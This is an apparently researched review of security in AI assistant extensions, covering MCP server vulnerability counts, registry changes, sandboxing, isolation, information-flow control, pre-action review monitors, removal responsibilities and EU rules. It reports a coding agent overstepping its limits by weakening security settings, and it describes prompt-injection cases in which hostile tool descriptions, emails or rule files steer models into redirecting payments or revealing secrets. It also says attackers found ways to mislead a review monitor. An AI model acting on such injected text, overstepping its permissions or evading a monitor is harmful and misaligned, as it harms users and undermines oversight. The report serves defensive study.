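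This estimate is better read as a minimum, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan considers the miss rate small, as only two of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%) contained a real flaw. But the missed flaws may well matter more than that percentage suggests, because the scanner went through almost 249,000 files. If those 120 were typical, it missed flaws in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it produced. That number is uncertain, since it rests on only two cases and one person made all 414 judgments.

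### What zero poisoned descriptions can show

The scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, which would normally put the true rate below 0.03%, or about four servers. However, it recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Based on those 4,238, the upper limit is about 0.09%, still very low.

The result is good evidence that crude attacks, like the ones Invariant Labs demonstrated, are rare in the registry's public code. It is much weaker evidence about subtle attacks, because the scanner looked for telltale wording such as orders to hide an action from the user. Kraishan also had no poisoned descriptions to test the scanner on, and so could not measure how many it would miss. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the skills on ClawHub, where a clean verdict means only that no scanner flagged the skill.

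The scan also left out servers without public code. It did not connect to any running server, so it would miss an attacker who kept a clean description on GitHub but sent a different one from a remote server.

### Silent changes in the registry

Kraishan found from the version histories that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed.

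Most of these servers had rewritten their descriptions, often perhaps just to improve the wording, so the 40.6% is not the share of servers that changed what they do. It also leaves out servers with only one version, and when those are included the share falls to about 17% of the registry. Bharti's 89-day study found fewer changed descriptions partly because it included single-version servers and covered a shorter period.

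The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept the same name but changed their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, as when a developer changes hosting companies, but neither the registry nor the user's assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also contains no tool definitions, so a developer can change a tool without leaving a trace there.

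Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release. Kraishan concludes that a user's review is typically out of date the same day. That seems too strong, because developers often correct mistakes soon after a first release, before many people have installed the server.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one, so if 8% of stable servers had one, threefold odds would mean about 20% of servers with silent changes did. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the changes and the flaws. The comparison did not adjust for age or size, which may explain part of the link, since an older server has had more time to change and a larger one gives the scanner more code to flag. A registry could still use frequent changes to decide which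 servers to examine first.

### Popularity as a safety signal

Many users judge an extension by its popularity, which for tool servers usually means its number of GitHub stars. Kraishan found essentially no correlation between stars and security findings, but high-severity findings were less common among the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5% compared with 11.1% overall.

The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth of servers ranked by stars. Half of all the servers had no stars, so every server in that tenth had none and was placed there arbitrarily. Kraishan's suggestion that these servers were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers therefore can't be right.

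Stars were a better predictor of serious findings when Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age. In that comparison, a server with 1,000 stars had roughly one-fifth the odds of a serious finding of a server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. Users have to install all of a server's code, so the adjusted figure is of limited practical help.

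TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, from the research arm of the security vendor Trend Micro, similarly found that among 9,695 servers, the average number of security issues barely differed between popular and obscure servers, or between those that directories had verified and those they had not. TrendAI sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in telling customers that popularity and verification are not enough to show that a server is safe.

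False alarms may also hide some of the benefit of popularity in both studies, because a large, popular project has more code for a scanner to flag wrongly. Stars are therefore a poor reason to trust a server, but the evidence does not show that popular servers are as dangerous as obscure ones.

A server's connection method was more informative than its star count. Of the 308 servers that Kraishan found still offering SSE, an outdated way of connecting to a remote server, 44% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12% of servers using its replacement. Few users would know to check this, but an assistant could do it for them.

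### Why the earlier counts differ

Discussions of MCP security often cite figures from 2025, sometimes with the wrong denominator. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported general vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 servers it scanned, or 7.2%. The study collected 1,899 servers but scanned only those with at least ten stars. Its abstract gives the impression that the 7.2% applies to all 1,899, and Kraishan repeats this.

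Hasan and colleagues also reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, which seems to contradict Kraishan's finding of none. That is four of the 73 servers they managed to scan with Invariant Labs' tool, and they describe the four as potential poisoning. Even if all four detections were correct, so few cases mean the rate among similar servers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, gathered 67,057 entries from six registries and found 833 vulnerable servers. All 833 came from four of the registries, where the rates ranged from 1.2% to 4.4%, so dividing 833 by 67,057 to get an overall rate of 1.2% is misleading. Some entries also pointed to the same repository, so 67,057 is not a count of distinct servers.

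*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces and discarded 8,890 (52.4%) as placeholders, unused copies, abandoned projects or otherwise of little value. A study that includes such entries in its total will therefore report a much lower rate of flawed servers than one that removes them first.

Guo and colleagues also found that 4,095 of the remaining 8,060 servers used at least one sensitive function. The most common was a network request, which a flight search or email tool needs in order to work. The number measures what servers can do and is weak evidence of how many have flaws.

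| Count | Servers scanned | What counted as a problem | Result | Corrected for false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 in the official registry, 2026 | High-severity weaknesses, including exposure | 7.6% | Yes |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 with at least ten stars, 2025 | Anything a general code scanner rated as a vulnerability | 7.2% | No |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries, 2025 | Unsafe code in a tool | 1.2–4.4% | No, but 37 of 41 findings they checked were real |
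| TrendAI | 9,695 with directory listings, 2025–26 | Any issue beyond missing authentication alone | 23% | Not reported |

The first two results are almost identical by coincidence. Hasan and colleagues mostly found exposed passwords and keys, while Kraishan mostly found unauthenticated exposure.

Whether a study counts missing authentication as a flaw has an especially large effect on its estimate. TrendAI initially found issues in 5,832 servers, or 60% of its sample, then dropped the 3,573 whose only problem was missing authentication, leaving 2,259. Excluding unauthenticated exposure would have lowered Kraishan's high-severity estimate from 7.6% to about 0.7%. Either choice is defensible, because a missing sign-in check matters a lot on a server that strangers can reach but very little on one that only the user's own computer can contact.

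Precision varies just as widely. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched about 19,000 server repositories for Trend Micro using a language model, which reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass left just over 15,000. They sampled 2,287 of these, and another model selected 438 as credible. Human reviewers confirmed 93, or about 4% of the sample. By contrast, analysts confirmed 83% of the SCAN-MCP reports that Zha and colleagues had them test.

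Oliveira and Fiser estimated from their sample that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable flaws. But they mistakenly applied the rate at which reports proved real, 4%, to the number of repositories. Applying that rate to the 15,000 reports gives roughly 600 flaws, some of which probably share a repository. The true number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that the second model rejected.

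### Careless servers and hostile ones

Nearly all the problems in these counts look like carelessness rather than malice. A developer who leaves a server open to the network has made a mistake that an attacker might use. Some mistakes mainly endanger the developer. For example, Hasan and colleagues found exposed keys for paid AI services, which a thief could use to run up a bill in the developer's name.

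There is much less evidence of deliberately hostile servers. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, but most were demonstrations, including one that teaches people about security flaws. Others only instructed the model to use a second tool, in one case to mark emails as handled.

TrendAI lists 185 cases of "malicious behavior", but that category includes every prompt injection. It calls the problem a growing concern, especially for providers whose servers accept questions in ordinary language, which sounds more like a design weakness than malice.

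These scanners would also miss some hostile servers. The line in postmark-mcp that copied users' mail to the server's developer was ordinary email code, which none of Kraishan's eight classes covers. The hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub show that low counts for tool servers don't imply low counts for other extensions.

Carelessness can also expose servers to attack. Li and Gao found 516 listings that a stranger could have taken over because the GitHub account names they pointed to were available to register. On one registry, they also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published in their setup examples. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used any of them to alter the developer's server directly. When the researchers checked again, only one token remained, and it had expired.

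### What nobody has counted

None of these studies measures how many users were harmed. A scan can show that a flaw exists, but not whether anyone exploited it or what they took. Measuring harm would require incident reports, or records from the companies whose assistants call the servers. Download figures are a poor substitute, as the uncertainty over postmark-mcp's victims showed.

Lists of publicly disclosed flaws are more reliable than raw scanner output, but they are short. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 24 disclosures up to February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 servers because it also draws on projects' own security notices and bug reports. These lists depend heavily on where researchers looked, and a disclosed flaw may have had no victims.

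Private and unlisted servers are the other large gap. Companies write tool servers for their own staff and have no reason to register them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) comes closest to studying servers outside the registries. It identified 640 servers that anyone could reach over the internet and tested 414 of them while they were running, which led to 68 registered security advisories. But these servers are probably not typical of those inside a company's network.

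The counts are also skewed toward open-source projects. In the four registries that Li and Gao scanned, more than 99% of the listings linked to public GitHub repositories. Many of the services that people attach to ChatGPT or Claude run on private code, and no comparable count of their flaws exists.

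## Sandboxes, isolation and limits on where data can flow

A host cannot identify in advance which of a user's extensions are carelessly written or malicious, but it can limit what a bad one can do. OpenAI takes this approach to prompt injection, designing its agents to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A host can set such limits around an extension's code, between extensions, on the data that passes from one tool to another, and just before an action.

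### Confining the code

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so a prompt injection that manipulates the model's output does not remove them. A common type of sandbox is the container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a file modeled on Android's permissions that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, running commands or contacting the internet. When the server starts, the user replaces the general entries with exact ones, for example a single folder that the server may read but not change. The server then runs in a container that blocks all other access. The server's code needs no changes, which matters because many developers would not rewrite a working server.

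The researchers had language models read the code of 296 popular servers and draft a manifest for each. According to these drafts, 83% of the servers needed to contact the internet, 80% to read environment variables and 74% to read files, so at least 37% needed all three. That is enough access to find a password and send it over the internet. General permissions would do little to restrain such a server, and most of the protection comes from naming the exact folder and web address it can use.

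The paper reports that 80.9% of the drafts were correct, but few developers checked them. Of the 96 who received a draft, 17 accepted it, four rejected it, and most never replied. Separately, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the drafts matched these exactly. The other 20 drafts left out a needed permission 23 times and added an unnecessary one six times. Leaving out a permission is the safer error, though it might stop a server from working.

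Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 hostile or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped all the attacks for eight servers, some for a ninth, and none for the other five. For instance, it blocked an altered Google Maps server that tried to contact a different address. It did not stop a time-zone tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through another server that had permission to make them.

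The paper's conclusion that the system "effectively prevents malicious intents" is too broad. The container stopped attacks that needed a forbidden file, command or address, but did not stop those that could work within the permissions.

The slowdown is small. Servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and typical operations took less than a millisecond longer. The burden on users' attention is greater, because they have to approve folders and addresses, and approve them again whenever these change.

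The container also installs the server's package before the network limits take effect, so any code that runs during installation has less restricted network access than the server will have later. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so a host that checks only the first address against a list of trusted websites may approve a request that ends up at another site. The container's firewall should catch this, because it checks every connection the server makes.

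Coding agents differ in how restricted they are by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but needs approval for network access. Users often loosen these limits. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost any Python program.

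Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox, according to Red Hat, and some of their scripts start automatically in every session, before the user types anything.

None of these measures can confine a remote server, which runs on the developer's own machines.

### Keeping extensions apart

Even if each local server runs in its own container, the servers' descriptions and results still end up together in the model's context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that gives each extension a separate context.

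The design has a hub and spokes. The hub receives the user's request and selects an extension to handle it. Each extension runs in its own spoke, with its own instance of the model and its own memory, so one extension's description cannot influence the model that works with another. If an extension needs help from another, its spoke sends the hub a request in a fixed format. The hub passes it on only with the user's consent, and the reply returns the same way. Chrome similarly separates web pages from an add-on's core.

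The researchers compared IsolateGPT with an ordinary assistant they had built, in which all extensions shared one context. In one test, which involved no attacker, a user booked a doctor's appointment and mentioned recent heart surgery, then asked for a flight to Paris. The travel extension's description invited the model to share any personal information it had already recorded, and the ordinary assistant passed the medical details to the travel company. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. The user refused and then had to supply the booking details by hand.

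The IsolateGPT evaluation also included 1,598 attacks in which one extension tried to control another or steal data. The attacks worked 20.2% of the time on the ordinary assistant. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission request, always with a warning, and the rest failed without involving the user.

An attack on IsolateGPT could therefore succeed only if the user approved it despite the warning. This is an improvement, but people approve most of the prompts they see. The test also counted warnings only during attacks, so it did not measure how often harmless requests would trigger one. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, and a current model would resist more of these attacks even without isolation.

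Separation did not make the assistant less capable. Both versions completed all the test tasks that needed one extension or several independent ones, and both scored 95% on tasks in which extensions had to work together. The extra steps made IsolateGPT slower, but by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the queries.

Isolation helps less when a single extension, such as a mailbox, can supply all three parts of Willison's condition for data theft. In another test, a hostile email instructed the model to steal a document from the user's cloud drive. IsolateGPT confined the instruction to the email extension, so it could not reach the drive without the user's consent. The instruction could still reach other private messages in the same mailbox. Those messages were protected only because IsolateGPT asks the user before any irreversible action, such as sending an email, even if the user has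 permanently allowed two extensions to work together.

### Separating instructions from data

Willison had earlier proposed splitting the assistant into two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. Hostile text then can't determine which tools the assistant uses. But *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper extending this work, notes that an attacker may still be able to change the data in a correctly chosen tool call, such as the address on an email.

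CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Suppose a user writes, "Summarize this week's messages about the Lisbon trip and email the summary to Ana."

1. A planning model receives the request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the messages, has them summarized, looks up Ana's address in the user's contacts and sends the email.
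2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It calls the email extension and stores each message with a tag that lists its source and permitted readers.
3. Another model, which cannot call any tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. A hostile message may mislead this model, but the model can only return text.
4. The interpreter tags the summary according to the messages behind it. If Ana could read all of them but Marco could read only one, the summary may go to Ana but not to Marco.
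5. Before the email goes out, a policy examines the tool, the recipient, the text and the tags, and either allows the call or denies it.

An instruction in a message to copy in a stranger does not change the list of recipients, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the message. If the user had asked to send the summary to whatever address Marco mentioned, the address would be tagged as coming from a message, and the policy could deny the call for that reason.

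Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is. In a simple version of this scheme, the whole conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the model reads one untrusted message, and the assistant can then no longer use tools for tasks such as sending email. This would be safe but would rule out a lot of ordinary office work.

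FIDES avoids much of this by hiding a tool's result in a variable, but only if showing it to the planning model would make the conversation more confidential or less trusted. If the planning model needs information from a hidden result, the system can restrict the answer to a fixed form. For example, a yes-or-no answer about whether a message mentions a date leaves no room for instructions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that FIDES enforces deterministic policies. The same labels always lead to the same decision, however persuasive the hostile text is. This is a stronger assurance than a low attack success rate, which depends on the attacks tested. But it covers only what the policies forbid, so a hostile message could still make the summary for Ana give the wrong departure time.

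These designs also make some useful requests difficult. If a user says, "Do what my manager asked in her last email," the next step depends on text that the planning model is not supposed to follow. Someone also has to write the policies and assign accurate labels. An email's recipient list shows who may read it, but it is much harder to determine who may read one row of a company database. If the labels are too strict, the assistant will refuse legitimate work, and users may turn the protection off.

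*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes writing the plans in Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where a program will send data. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must or must not happen over time. Software can then check whether a plan meets these requirements before it runs, including whether a required step will eventually happen.

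Extensions also pose a problem for any design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. A planning model must be given information about the tools and skills it can use, so a poisoned tool description or a malicious skill could end up among the trusted instructions.

An extension can also move untrusted text into a trusted channel. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official Claude Code marketplace, read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their contents to the model through such a channel. Anyone who could place a file in the project could steer the model. Red Hat reports that when the security firm Pluto Security tried five such files on Claude Opus 4.6, all five led the model to reveal secrets, and it flagged none as an attack. Anthropic closed the bug report, saying the plugin was working as designed because the user had already chosen to trust the folder.

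### A separate check before an action

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT. They pursue goals in the background and can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. On December 2, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were available to Plus subscribers worldwide and on by default for Enterprise customers. Users will often be away while a dot works, so OpenAI can't rely on them to approve every step.

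OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before the dot acts. The workspace is a cloud computer that the user can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. The workspace should keep harmful code away from the user's files, although a user can also let a dot work directly on a laptop.

When a dot looks for useful work that nobody has requested, its connections to apps are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything. However, a search still gives the extension's developer whatever the model puts in the search field. Actions that could affect accounts or share information have to pass a check called auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot.

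OpenAI describes an auto-review feature in Codex, in which a separate agent makes decisions that would otherwise go to the user. This agent receives a short record of the conversation and the exact action that Codex proposes. It approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have meant interrupting someone for all 720.

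Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases:

| Type of case | Share the reviewer denied |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same, plus attempts to delete or tamper with data | 90.2% |
| Codex overstepping without an attacker, for example by weakening security settings | 90.3% |

OpenAI says that most of the misses in the wider set of prompt injections were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The figures cover coding and date from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4. They are so only a rough guide to how well the check works for dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email, shopping and other personal business.

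When OpenAI had people and automated systems attack the reviewer, they also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The company does not expect this kind of check ever to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer receives relevant tool results, unlike the checking model in Anthropic's auto mode. This is probably a weakness because those results may contain hostile text, but it also gives the reviewer more information for judging whether an action makes sense.

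According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex version, the reviewer examines a tool call only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. The reviewer might therefore never examine calls to a tool that sends data but is labeled read-only, especially if the user connected the tool's server directly, without OpenAI's directory review.

### An email with an extra recipient

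The request to email Ana a summary can go wrong in two ways, both of which send the same extra copy to someone else. Hostile text may cause the model to put another address in the tool call, or the model may make a correct call and the extension's own code may add the address afterwards, as postmark-mcp did.

| Boundary | Hostile text puts the address in the call | The extension's code adds the address |
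|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a list of permitted addresses | Misses it, because the email service is on the list | Misses it, unless the code contacts a different service |
| Separate context for each extension | Blocks hostile text from other extensions; if the text is in the mailbox, the user has to spot the address before approving | Misses it |
| Data tracking, as in CaMeL or FIDES | Catches it, if the policy covers recipients | Misses it |
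| Separate check before the action | Probably catches it, if the call goes to review | Misses it |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* makes the same point about sandboxes that permit email, where an injected instruction can send out private data in a plausible message. Data tracking has the clearest advantage here because the policy can check the address against its source. A separate reviewer could also catch this by comparing the tool call with what the user wrote, but it might accept a convincing explanation for the extra recipient.

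All four miss the address that the extension adds. CaMeL, FIDES and auto-review check the call before it leaves the host, when Ana is still the only recipient. The sandbox acts later, but the traffic would look like normal email, as with postmark-mcp. No sandbox can stop an extension from misusing access that the user properly gave it. Pinning helps only if the pinned version is clean.

The remaining option is to grant less access. An email service could issue a token that works only for recipients the user has approved, and could then itself reject an extra copy addressed to anyone else. The host could also compare the service's record of sent mail with the calls the model made, which would reveal the copying after the first message instead of after thousands.

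OpenAI is testing narrower access for businesses with a preview of specialist agents, each of which has its own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. A hostile extension attached to one of these agents could still misuse the invoices, but it could not use the agent's credentials to open an employee's mailbox.

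## Who must fix or remove an unsafe extension

Limited access reduces the harm a bad extension can do, but once someone discovers the problem, somebody still has to fix or remove the extension. No single party can do the whole job:

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix the code, withdraw the package, shut down a remote server | Remove copies already on users' computers |
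| Registry or directory | Remove the listing, ban the account, publish the reason | Reach installed copies or other directories |
| Assistant maker | Block the extension in its own host, delete the tokens it stores, warn users | Protect users of other hosts |
| Account provider, such as Google or Salesforce | Revoke the tokens it issued | Recover data already taken |
| Protocol maintainers | Change the standard and the official software kits | Make existing products adopt the change |
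| Employer | Block the extension for all staff, search the network for copies | Control employees' private accounts |
| User | Disconnect or uninstall the extension, replace passwords | Act before learning of the problem |

### Why removing a listing is not enough

Deleting the postmark-mcp package from npm did not stop the copies already installed. Browser add-ons can also stay installed after their store listings are gone, and deleting a skill's ClawHub listing would not by itself remove the skill's folder from users' machines.

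Remote servers are easier to cut off because every call goes through the host. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025), disconnecting an app from ChatGPT revokes its access immediately. But in the Lisbon example, the travel company also holds a token that Google issued for the user's calendar. Disconnecting the company from ChatGPT would not cancel that token, so the user would also have to revoke it at Google.

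Account providers can cut off an unsafe extension for all their customers at once. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the Drift thefts by revoking all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, without waiting for hundreds of customers to respond. This also disconnected customers whose data was safe, but that disruption was minor compared with the thefts.

### What the directory terms require

Assistant makers' contracts place most of the responsibility on developers. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) make the developer "solely responsible" for an app, including its updates, and require the developer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from the app. Anthropic's directory terms have a similar clause. Both companies may test an extension or remove it at any time and for any reason, but neither accepts a duty to monitor it.

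OpenAI requires developers to tell it promptly when they discover a vulnerability or breach. Anthropic requires them to provide a way for Anthropic and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and to investigate those reports with reasonable care. Each company could adopt the other's rule, since OpenAI's depends on the developer noticing the problem and Anthropic's on someone else reporting it. Neither company's terms set a deadline for a fix or require the developer to warn users, although privacy law may.

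Anthropic's terms cover removal from its directories but don't mention copies that people have already installed. OpenAI can remove an app from its services altogether, which should also stop existing users from reaching it through ChatGPT.

Users get little protection from these contracts. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users connect third-party apps at their own risk, and OpenAI is not responsible for their data once it reaches an outside service. Users are also responsible for what their dots do. The same terms describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them and lets ChatGPT suggest them.

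### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security publicly disagreed with Anthropic about who should fix a weakness in how products start local tool servers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces the weakness to MCP's official software kits, which developers use to build hosts and servers. In some products built with these kits, an attacker could run commands on the machine.

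OX regarded this as a design flaw and repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, calling the behavior "expected". It considered the kits' way of starting local servers a secure default and held each product's developer responsible for checking outside input. Anthropic did not object to OX publishing its findings.

The MCP project takes much the same position in its security policy, which does not name OX. Its maintainers reason that a malicious local server can already run code once someone has started it. The kits do not protect the host and the server from each other, so anyone who wants to confine a local server must isolate it themselves. The maintainers do treat injection bugs in the kits themselves as vulnerabilities, and they coordinate fixes across programming languages so that publishing a flaw in one kit does not leave the others exposed.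 The project's security group leaves hardening guides for particular hosts to the companies that make those hosts (Model Context Protocol).

This reasoning is convincing for a server that the user chose to install. It is weaker for the products in which, according to OX, an outsider could start a program that nobody had chosen. The developers of those products should have checked the input. But when many developers make the same mistake, a safer default usually works better than more advice, as Google's compulsory rules for Chrome add-ons showed. OX lists ten affected products and marks only three as patched.

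OX suggested that the kits should start only programs named in a manifest or on an approved list. It claimed this would instantly protect all the products built on them, but those products would first have to adopt the new kits. One of the ten flaws OX listed is a way around an approved list. The restriction could also break legitimate local servers, since these can be almost any program.

OX sells protection against this weakness, and its headline figures describe possible exposure. Its figure of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is far higher than the 7,000 or so servers it found publicly accessible. OX ran commands on six live platforms, so at least some products had the weakness. It also reports that nine of the 11 MCP registries it tested accepted a malicious trial entry. If registries accept hostile servers this easily, leaving the problem to product developers is riskier.

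### Which defenses are missing

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask who could stop each attack earliest. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) does this for 49 attacks on MCP systems, which it divides into six layers: the model, the host, the client software that connects the host to servers, the tool server, the network, and the registry and supply chain.

The researchers assigned each attack to the layer where someone first has enough authority and information to prevent it, and named a second layer to limit the damage if prevention fails. For a server that turns hostile after approval, the registry is the first layer and the host is the second. The registry can examine only what the developer submits, but the host may be able to observe the new behavior when the server runs.

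The researchers then judged which attacks 13 existing defenses could cover. Eleven cover tool poisoning, although Kraishan's registry scan found no cases of it. None covers control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text redirects a series of tool calls. Ten cover no network-layer attacks, and none covers more than 38% of host-layer attacks. The researchers think defenses concentrate on tools because tools are the easiest part to inspect.

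The percentages deserve little weight because they reflect what each defense is designed to do, and the researchers did not test any of them against attacks. Their tables also conflict. ToolHive, a system for managing tool servers, covers every registry attack in one table and none in another. Both tables show thin coverage of the network and host layers, but the study left out the protections that companies build into their own assistants, such as Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review. Commercial products may therefore defend the host layer better than the study suggests.

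### Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Most apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026.

*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, gives the deadlines for reporting an exploited vulnerability. After learning of one, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to provide more detail. Once a fix exists, it has 14 days to submit its final report. The EU's reporting platform does not yet record when the manufacturer became aware of the vulnerability, so manufacturers have to keep their own evidence.

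Severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget. A company whose extension was hijacked, as Cyberhaven's was, would therefore probably have to report the hijacking if the Act covered the extension.

Many extensions do not. In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the Act's scope, which is not binding, although Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects authorities to rely on it. Based on the Act's introductory text and the summary of the guidance in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the main types of extension would probably fall as follows:

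| Extension | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Local tool server sold for a price | Covered |
| Free local server that a company uses to earn money from another service | Probably covered |
| Free open-source server from a company that also sells a paid version | Lighter duties for the free version |
| Free open-source server from an individual who earns nothing from it | Outside |
| Remote server that people use only through an assistant | Usually outside |
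| Remote server that the same company's installed app needs in order to work | Covered as part of that app |

The travel company's server might therefore fall under the Act if the company's own phone app depended on it, but not if people used it only through ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether a skill that contains only written instructions would count as software.

The Act's lighter duties apply to stewards, which are organizations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The European Commission explains that stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. They do not face fines under the Act. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3* advises stewards to notify affected users as well. Notifying users may do more to get an unsafe extension removed than reporting it to an authority.

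From December 2027, the Act also requires manufacturers to handle a product's vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. An update that changes a product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks can count as a new product and require a new assessment. Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer, even if someone else wrote the original. This rule could cover some unannounced changes by an extension's new owner.

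These rules should help when an honest company discovers an attack on its own product, but they will do much less about malicious extensions, because attackers are unlikely to report their own. Most remote servers and the free skills that hobbyists publish will often fall outside the Act.

### Advice from security agencies

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance on AI agents on May 1, 2026, with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the guidance extends purchasing and supply-chain reviews to AI agents, which may depend on third-party tools.

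NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published the same month, deals specifically with tool servers. NSA warns that silent changes to trusted servers often require no new approval. It advises organizations to keep an inventory of their MCP agents and tools, with their versions and patch history, and to scan their networks for unauthorized servers. An employer needs this information to remove a bad extension from every computer.

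The NSA also recommends choosing projects that are actively maintained, because many popular servers no longer are. If someone discovers a flaw in an abandoned server, there may be nobody to fix it, and removing the server may be the only practical remedy.

On the question that divided OX and Anthropic, NSA calls for both more careful work by developers of MCP products and clearer protocol specifications. That seems fair, since a better standard would prevent some mistakes, but developers would still have to check their own products.

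### Central control and competition

An assistant's maker can block an unsafe extension for all its users at once, including those who don't know about the problem. In an open ecosystem, many directories and hosts must each block it separately, and some will be slow. Microsoft, for example, was slow to act on malicious add-ons that Google had already removed from its own store.

Central control protects users only if the company that has it acts. Anthropic declined to fix the calendar attack that LayerX reported, and GitHub saw no need to change Copilot after Plugin4Shell. Open ecosystems make it easier for outsiders to find problems, as Koi did on ClawHub, and let users move to another host or directory if they disagree with a company's decision.

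A company that can remove extensions can use that power against competitors. OpenAI offers its own products and can remove an app for any reason. It doesn't promise any particular placement in its directory or in ChatGPT's suggestions, and it reserves the right to charge publication fees later. In *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it might feature or recommend apps that resonate with users. Being featured or recommended could matter more to a developer than being listed, since many people will use whatever ChatGPT suggests.

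The rules on data also favor OpenAI. Developers may not use the requests they receive from ChatGPT to build competing models, while OpenAI's terms with its users may allow it to use the apps' responses to improve its own services. These terms are not evidence that OpenAI has treated a rival unfairly, but if OpenAI removed an app, the developer might not be able to tell whether the reason was security or business. OpenAI at least offers an appeal, which Anthropic's directory terms do not mention.

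Assistant makers could separate emergency removals from commercial decisions, much as Chrome treats known malware differently from other removed add-ons. They could cut off an extension immediately on good evidence that it stole data, then tell the developer why and allow an appeal. If an extension only broke a listing rule, they could remove it from the directory and let existing users decide whether to keep it. Publishing the reasons for security removals would also help other directories, as Microsoft's quick response to the researchers' report suggests.
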